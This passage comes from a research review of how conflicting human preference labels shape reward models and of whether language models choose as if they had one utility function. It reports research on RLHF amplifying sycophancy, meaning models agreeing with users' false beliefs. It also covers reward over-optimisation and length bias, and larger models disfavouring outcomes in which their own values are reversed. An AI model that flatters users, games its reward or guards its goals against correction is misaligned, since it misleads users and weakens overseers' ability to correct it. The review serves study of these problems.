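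This is surprising, because one would expect a model to learn more errors from false labels on clear cases. It also fits poorly with a result in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF with the data in different orders. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average gave a higher score to the response the labeller had rejected, even after training on that label.

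They then sorted the pairs by this average, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on unseen comparisons, and those trained on the next two did no better than chance. The remaining tenths were useful, although the highest was not the best to train on. On this evidence, swapping the labels of the lowest 30% should have helped or done little. Wang and colleagues trained on each group in isolation, whereas Wu changed one group within the full dataset, so the results are not directly comparable. But the claim that errors on close pairs do the most damage rests for now on Wu's two models.

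### Discounting contested labels

Developers could give less influence to any labels that teach a reward model nothing or mislead it. Wang and colleagues replaced each label with a target probability calculated from the ten models' average. The target is about 50% when the average favours neither response. When the average strongly contradicts the label, the target falls below 50%, so training pushes the reward model against the label. They report more stable training and better policies.

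GPT-4 provided a check on this method of finding bad labels. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the pairs that the ten models scored highest, 54.4% of those scored near zero and 16.4% of those scored lowest. This shows that low scores pick out labels that most judges would reject. It can't show that those labels are mistakes, because models trained on the same votes will also give a low score to a firm minority preference whenever they can predict the majority's choice.

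Huang, Zong and colleagues presented a newer method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026). It estimates how reliable each labeller is, infers a "latent ground truth" for each pair, and adjusts the training objective so that pairs with strong agreement count for more. They report that it outperforms widely used methods on alignment benchmarks. Like Wang and colleagues, they assume that each pair has a true answer that labellers can get wrong. Such a method could rate a labeller with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable, and the preferences of people like them would then influence the policy even less.

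The two kinds of adjustment affect sharpening differently. Changing a label's target from 100% to 55% changes the score difference that fits it best, and therefore the best policy. Giving a pair less weight in the loss doesn't change its best-fitting score difference. The weight matters only because the same network has to fit every pair and training stops early. A down-weighted 51–49 pair may then stay close to its starting odds, which is arguably better than 98 to 2 for a matter of taste.

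### A shared bias from label to policy

Errors that all favour the same kind of reply can move an even vote away from 50%, and optimisation then amplifies the shift. In the hypothetical case where strain on labellers shifted an even vote to 53–47 in favour of the more comforting reply, that reply would make up 77% of the policy's output at β = 0.1 and over 99.99% at β = 0.01.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias of this kind grows. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses that the starting model would write, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ the same average over its corrections. After optimisation,

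$$\text{odds of agreeing} = \text{starting odds of agreeing} \times \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $M_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger of the two. When optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing responses have the higher average score. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never endorses the false belief, optimisation has few agreeing responses to amplify.

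To connect the scores to the labels, the researchers use pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correction, since only these can show which kind labellers favour. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing response, then average these over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, this average equals the gap between the average scores of the agreeing responses and the corrections. The reward then has the same bias as the labels, and policy training amplifies it.

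Agreement with the user can win most comparisons and still become less common under weak optimisation. Suppose that one flattering reply gets 55% of the vote against each of nine weak corrections but only 5% against one excellent correction. In log-odds, each narrow win contributes about +0.20 and the heavy loss contributes −2.94. The average is −0.11, so weak optimisation would make this policy less sycophantic.

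Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. A supportive answer may seem kinder, or the labeller may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, as in Anthropic's helpfulness collection. The prompt then reveals the labeller's beliefs, so the reward model can learn that labellers prefer to hear their own opinions. That preference would be hidden if someone else wrote the prompts. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly.

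To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added either a false suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

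This is good evidence for the link from reward to policy, particularly because the researchers measured each prompt's tilt on responses from a different model. The link from labels to reward rests on the proof, since the researchers did not examine any human labels in these experiments. The reward models also favoured corrections on most prompts, so optimisation doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and how strongly each one tilts.

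The paper also derives the smallest change that would stop the growth, which is to subtract $\beta \ln(M_{\text{agree}}/M_{\text{correct}})$ from the score of every agreeing response whenever that number is positive. The researchers did not test this correction. The correction needs a program that can tell agreement from neutrality, and a policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes instead.

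### Scores that keep rising

Averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ depend more and more on the highest scores as β shrinks, so a reward model that helps under weak optimisation can do harm under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 3, perhaps because the reward model overrates their flattery. If the starting model agrees half the time, the best policy at β = 1 agrees only 30% of the time. At β = 0.1 it agrees almost always, and nearly all its replies come from the overrated 1%.

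Researchers call this general pattern over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the standard early study, found that score and quality eventually diverge. Over-optimisation still affects recent pipelines, and it is why DeepSeek used preference rewards only late in R1's training.

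Wu tested whether wrong labels produce something similar. A small Gemma model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Reward models trained on corrupted labels picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored each pick. With the original labels, selection improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, choosing the best of 64 was no better than choosing at random. Yet every model trained on corrupted labels gave its own picks steadily higher scores as it chose from more responses.

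The rise in a model's own scores is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as any one of them, even if the numbers are random. Developers therefore can't use the reward model's score to check the reward model. The lack of any gain at 50% is also expected, since labels with half of the winners swapped contain no information. The decline at lower rates of corruption is more informative, though the judge was itself trained on HH-RLHF and shares whatever mistakes that dataset's labellers made.

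A reward model trained on uninformative labels can still score longer responses higher. With half of the labels swapped, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. A policy optimised for those scores would learn to write longer responses, although the labels provided no evidence that longer responses were better.

Best-of-N is also a mild form of optimisation. Picking the best of 64 responses moves the policy from its starting point by a KL divergence of about 3.2, whereas Anthropic's 2022 policies could approach 100. Wu did not run full policy training, so the experiment does not show how a policy would behave under much stronger optimisation.

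### Decisive on each prompt

For each prompt, the optimal-policy formula uses only the votes and starting odds on that prompt, together with β. Optimisation can therefore make a policy decisive on every prompt without making it consistent across prompts.

Optimisation can magnify an inconsistency. Suppose that 51% of labellers prefer the rhyming goldfish poem when a user asks for "a short poem", and 49% prefer it when the user asks for "a little poem". With equal starting odds and β = 0.01, the best policy writes the rhyming poem 98% of the time for the first wording and 2% for the second, which turns a two-point difference in votes into a 96-point difference in behaviour. A real network may be more consistent because it generalises between similar prompts.

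The labelling bias that Shapira and colleagues describe also has this form. It favours whatever position the user takes, so it can push the policy towards opposite claims about the same subject in two conversations, both made with great confidence. Both claims would follow from a single rule, which is to agree with the user.

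## Whether trained models choose as if they had one objective

Strong optimisation doesn't guarantee that a model will choose consistently across prompts, so researchers have to test finished models. They usually ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one set of values predicts its answers. One set predicts large models' choices well on a fixed list of outcomes, but less well when researchers vary the outcomes or look for the same preferences in other behaviour.

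### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times and in both orders. For each pair, they could then calculate the percentage of answers that favoured each event, much like the split of votes among a group of labellers.

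The researchers then fitted a mean utility and a spread for each outcome to reproduce these percentages. As in distributional preference learning, the predicted chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on the difference between their means relative to their combined spread. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some pairs, favouring those with similar fitted means, where another answer is most informative.

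To check the fit, researchers leave some pairs out and count how often the fitted utilities predict the model's choice on them. This held-out accuracy depends on how they treat pairs that the model answers differently on different trials. If a model chooses A over B 75% of the time, no method can predict its individual answers on that pair with more than 75% accuracy. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences between films, reports held-out accuracies of 69% to 83%, which were 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy possible given how much each model's answers varied. Mazeika and colleagues count only the more frequent answer to each pair, which removes this limit, so accuracies from different studies may not be comparable.

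The other common measure is how often the choices among three outcomes form a cycle. Random answers would form one 25% of the time. The rate also depends on how decisive the model is. Suppose a model favours A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. If we sample one answer to each question, the answers form a cycle 21% of the time. If the model favours the same outcomes 99% of the time, the rate is 1%, although its ranking hasn't changed. Anything that makes a model more decisive can therefore make its choices look more transitive, provided that its more frequent answers don't form a cycle.

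Neither measure shows that the ranking has anything to do with values, because a model that always chose the longer description would get a perfect score on both.

### More decisive and more transitive choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. Larger models were more decisive and more often gave the same answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Their choices also formed fewer cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), with a rate below 1% in the largest models. A single utility function predicted the larger models' choices more accurately.

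In larger models, the fitted utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also added outcomes in which the model's own preferences had been reversed. Larger models ranked these outcomes lower when the reversal was more drastic, which recalls the argument that an agent will protect its goals. They say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

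Even the largest models sometimes chose "A" in both orders of the options, or "B" in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the options when the question forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utility function then fitted the remaining choices much better. This supports their interpretation, although averaging would also hide a real effect of position on close choices.

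They also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the questions were translated into six other languages, reworded, or placed after long records of programming work. These changes made little difference, which is evidence against a very unstable objective, at least in these two models. However, a programming record gives a model no reason to apply a different standard, whereas a dangerous request might.

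### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

If a fitted ranking describes what a model is trying to bring about, the model should work harder for outcomes near the top. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a utility function for each model on each of four kinds of outcome: saving members of different religions, saving people in different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The 28 fits had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

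Some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for larger numbers. The religion outcomes, which had the highest average accuracy (0.986), combine a religious group with a number of people saved, so a model with that preference would be easy to predict on many of these pairs. The policy outcomes, which have no such numbers, averaged 0.921.

The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes offered.

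| What differed between the two prompts | Entry the table counts | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the top or bottom third | Top third | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, or none | Strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a preferred outcome had at most a small average effect. No model improved reliably on any of the four tasks, and larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing an essay did not help either. Asking the models to make an effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

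The experiment mostly compares good outcomes with better ones, because even a low-ranked outcome saves lives in three of the four groups. The effect of harmful outcomes suggests that the consequence a prompt attaches to success can matter, at least when that consequence is bad. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Harmlessness labels may have contributed to that training, but the researchers did not trace the effect to any particular stage of it.

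The rankings may still predict other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals and their advice about donations matched their stated preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The museum question also asks a model to state a choice, so success there is compatible with failure in the writing competition. A utility function can summarise a model's stated preferences without being a goal the model pursues in everything it does.

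### Making an option better by steps

A ranking of 500 fixed outcomes is also weak evidence of what a model would choose if one of them changed slightly. Someone who prefers a generator of average quality to a kayak should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models choose this way. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-version sets after people and GPT-5.5 checked them.

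They compared every step with 30 fixed statements and recorded how often each model chose the step (its win rate), asking ten times in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. In one of the paper's examples, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but the curve fails if the fifth rate is 48%, because that is lower than the fourth.

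On average, 59.5% of the curves passed across 16 model configurations. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model may therefore choose the better of two versions in a direct comparison, but choose it less often than the worse one when each is compared with something else. If improving A lowers its win rate against B from above 50% to below 50%, the model's preferences form a cycle, because it usually chooses A over B and the improved A over A, but B over the improved A.

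The 59.5% understates how orderly the models were, because one dip is enough for a curve to fail. If all six increases had the same independent chance of avoiding a dip, that chance would be about 92%. Most curves also came close to moving in a single direction. The best-fitting curves that only rose or only fell had an average $R^2$ of 0.932. On average, 77.2% of the curves showed a statistically significant trend, so the increases usually affected the models' choices.

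In another respect, the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve should pass when the fixed statement is so good or so bad that no version of the outcome could change the choice, but a model that ignored the differences between steps would also pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one.

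Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of curves, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 25.3% for the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Reasoning raised the rate by 17 to 33 percentage points in these three models, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model. These results show that the trend Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't extend to every reasonable test of coherence. They don't contradict that trend, because a model can have fewer cycles on a fixed list and still respond unevenly to small improvements.

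The researchers also suggest that models are less coherent on subjects that people disagree about, because the training data contains the disagreement. When models answered without reasoning, an average of 38% of curves passed on personal freedom, compared with 68% on life and species. If true, this would be relevant to conflicting labels, but the evidence is limited because personal freedom has three ladders, life and species has four, and religion, another subject on which models did poorly, has only one.

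Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture of order and instability in a much narrower task. Twelve models chose between investments with different expected returns and risks. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they responded sensibly to gradual changes in return and risk. But listing the investments in a different order, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one to the other. These shifts changed which investment the model chose only when it was nearly indifferent.

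### One noisy ranking or several

Researchers usually treat the remaining inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead have several internally consistent rankings and answer from different ones on different occasions. Pooling choices from several consistent rankings can produce cycles, as it can with human labellers.

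Seven open-weight models were tested on four sets of 50 items. In two sets, which had correct answers, the models had to say which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the third, they chose the funnier of two jokes. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes, they chose which of two people a car should sacrifice.

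The researchers first tested for choices that no single ranking could produce if every item had the same amount of noise. Under such a ranking, if poem A beats poem B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of it and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from the best-fitting single ranking. Nearly every combination of model and task had a larger shortfall than chance would explain. This was also true when the researchers analysed one wording and one order at a time.

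For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Most violations were smaller. For a typical wording and order, the average excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

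Chawla and colleagues say that the utility function Mazeika and colleagues fitted is among the models this test rules out. That seems to be a mistake, because the function gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a spread of 4, B a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and C a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. Then A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. So a single utility function can produce the violation. It can't produce a cycle among the more frequent answers, like the one in the example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half of the time.

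#### How the mixture works

To describe several rankings at once, Chawla and colleagues use a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture first picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, which allows for answers given at random, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's scores $\theta_k$. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

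$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,j})\right]$$

With three equally likely rankings, the mixture can reproduce the two-to-one cycle among the goldfish poems.

A ranking that the mixture rarely uses shouldn't count as much as one it uses often. The researchers therefore report an effective number of rankings:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

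Two rankings used equally often count as 2 effective rankings, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as only 1.4. The researchers found three rankings in people's answers to the moral dilemmas, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or about 2.6 effective rankings. The table lists the numbers for the models, with an asterisk beside each fit that the researchers considered unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
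|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The highest estimates of the number of rankings are the least certain, because the mixture could use at most five and, in tests on artificial data, it recovered up to four well but became less reliable at five. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

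#### What the extra rankings might be

The results on moral dilemmas fit the idea that models contain several systems of values. The main human ranking favors children and pregnant women, while the second favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the main human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). Averaging human preferences and then sharpening the result could produce this pattern, since the minority's ranking is missing. But Gemma 3 12B has two rankings that match neither of the human ones, and on jokes Gemma 4 has about three. The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from one model on one task, and nobody has shown that the model's training labels included anything like these dilemmas.

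Several models' choices about half-lives and city populations took two or more rankings to describe, which is harder to explain by a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of cities places Denver 41st out of 50, but two of its other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items.

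A single ranking in which Denver had a very wide spread might predict many of the same choices. The researchers compared their mixture with a Bradley–Terry model and with one that adds random answers, but not with a utility function that gives each item its own spread, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires several rankings. They acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings and that they have no independent evidence, such as the models' reasoning, that the rankings are real.

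The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained, because at least some violations must have a cause other than switching between rankings. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the mixture had only one ranking, yet violations of strong stochastic transitivity exceeded those in the simulations by 7.7 points, one of the largest differences in the study.

Even if the rankings are real, they differ from the context-dependent objectives that conflicting labels might produce. The mixture picks a ranking at random for each comparison, regardless of the prompt. A model that had learned to be helpful with ordinary requests and cautious with dangerous ones would switch between these objectives depending on the prompt. To detect that, researchers would have to ask the model about the same outcomes in both kinds of conversation and check whether its ranking changed.

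### What connects these choices to preference labels

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the several rankings come from text by millions of authors and feedback from many labellers, but they tested neither explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that this is because their pretraining text overlaps. If so, preference labels may have had little influence on these rankings. But the utilities could also be similar because developers collected similar labels or trained their models on one another's responses.

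These tests also include comparisons that labellers don't usually judge, such as whether a kayak is better than a fall in poverty. Labellers' disagreements could affect a model's ranking of world events only if the model generalised far beyond the labelled comparisons.

Comparing a model before and after preference training would help. The nearest result is from Ajayi and colleagues, who tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been trained to predict text. It passed on 10.1% of curves, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But post-training includes much more than preference labels, and the researchers scored the two versions differently. For the text-prediction model, they used the probabilities it assigned to the answers, which can take any value, so even a tiny dip fails the curve. For the finished model, they used its actual answers, generated at the setting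 that always picks the most likely one. Repeating a question then adds little, and most win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, which hides tiny dips. This difference in scoring could explain much of the gap.

Similar comparisons can also mislead because a model that fails to follow the instruction to answer "A" or "B" will look incoherent, whatever it has learned about the outcomes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared text-prediction models with their instruction-trained versions as judges of writing. The text-prediction models couldn't do the judging task properly, so the researchers declined to attribute the differences to post-training.

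Two experiments did change a model's preferences by training. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play American citizens with different backgrounds and politics, six for each question, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting vote shares. Llama's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on unseen questions, which were new pairings from the same pool of 373 outcomes. Each voter's identity was hidden context, so this comes close to training on the pooled labels of people who disagree, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They report that the trained model chose its highest-utility option in open-ended questions 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. They don't report whether its choices formed more or fewer cycles.

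Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to adopt a chosen attitude to financial risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. Because their training data came from a single utility function, the result shows that consistent data can produce a consistent preference in a narrow task, but not what inconsistent data would do.

None of these studies compares a model immediately before and after preference training, or trains copies of a model on labels with different amounts of conflict and then measures their coherence. Researchers could take an instruction-trained model that already answers forced-choice questions reliably, then train one copy on labels from people who agree and another on labels from people who don't, with everything else held constant. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the labels caused a model's choices to fit one utility function well or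 poorly.

The studies also tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Chawla and colleagues tested models with up to 35 billion parameters. Ajayi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. None of these four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.
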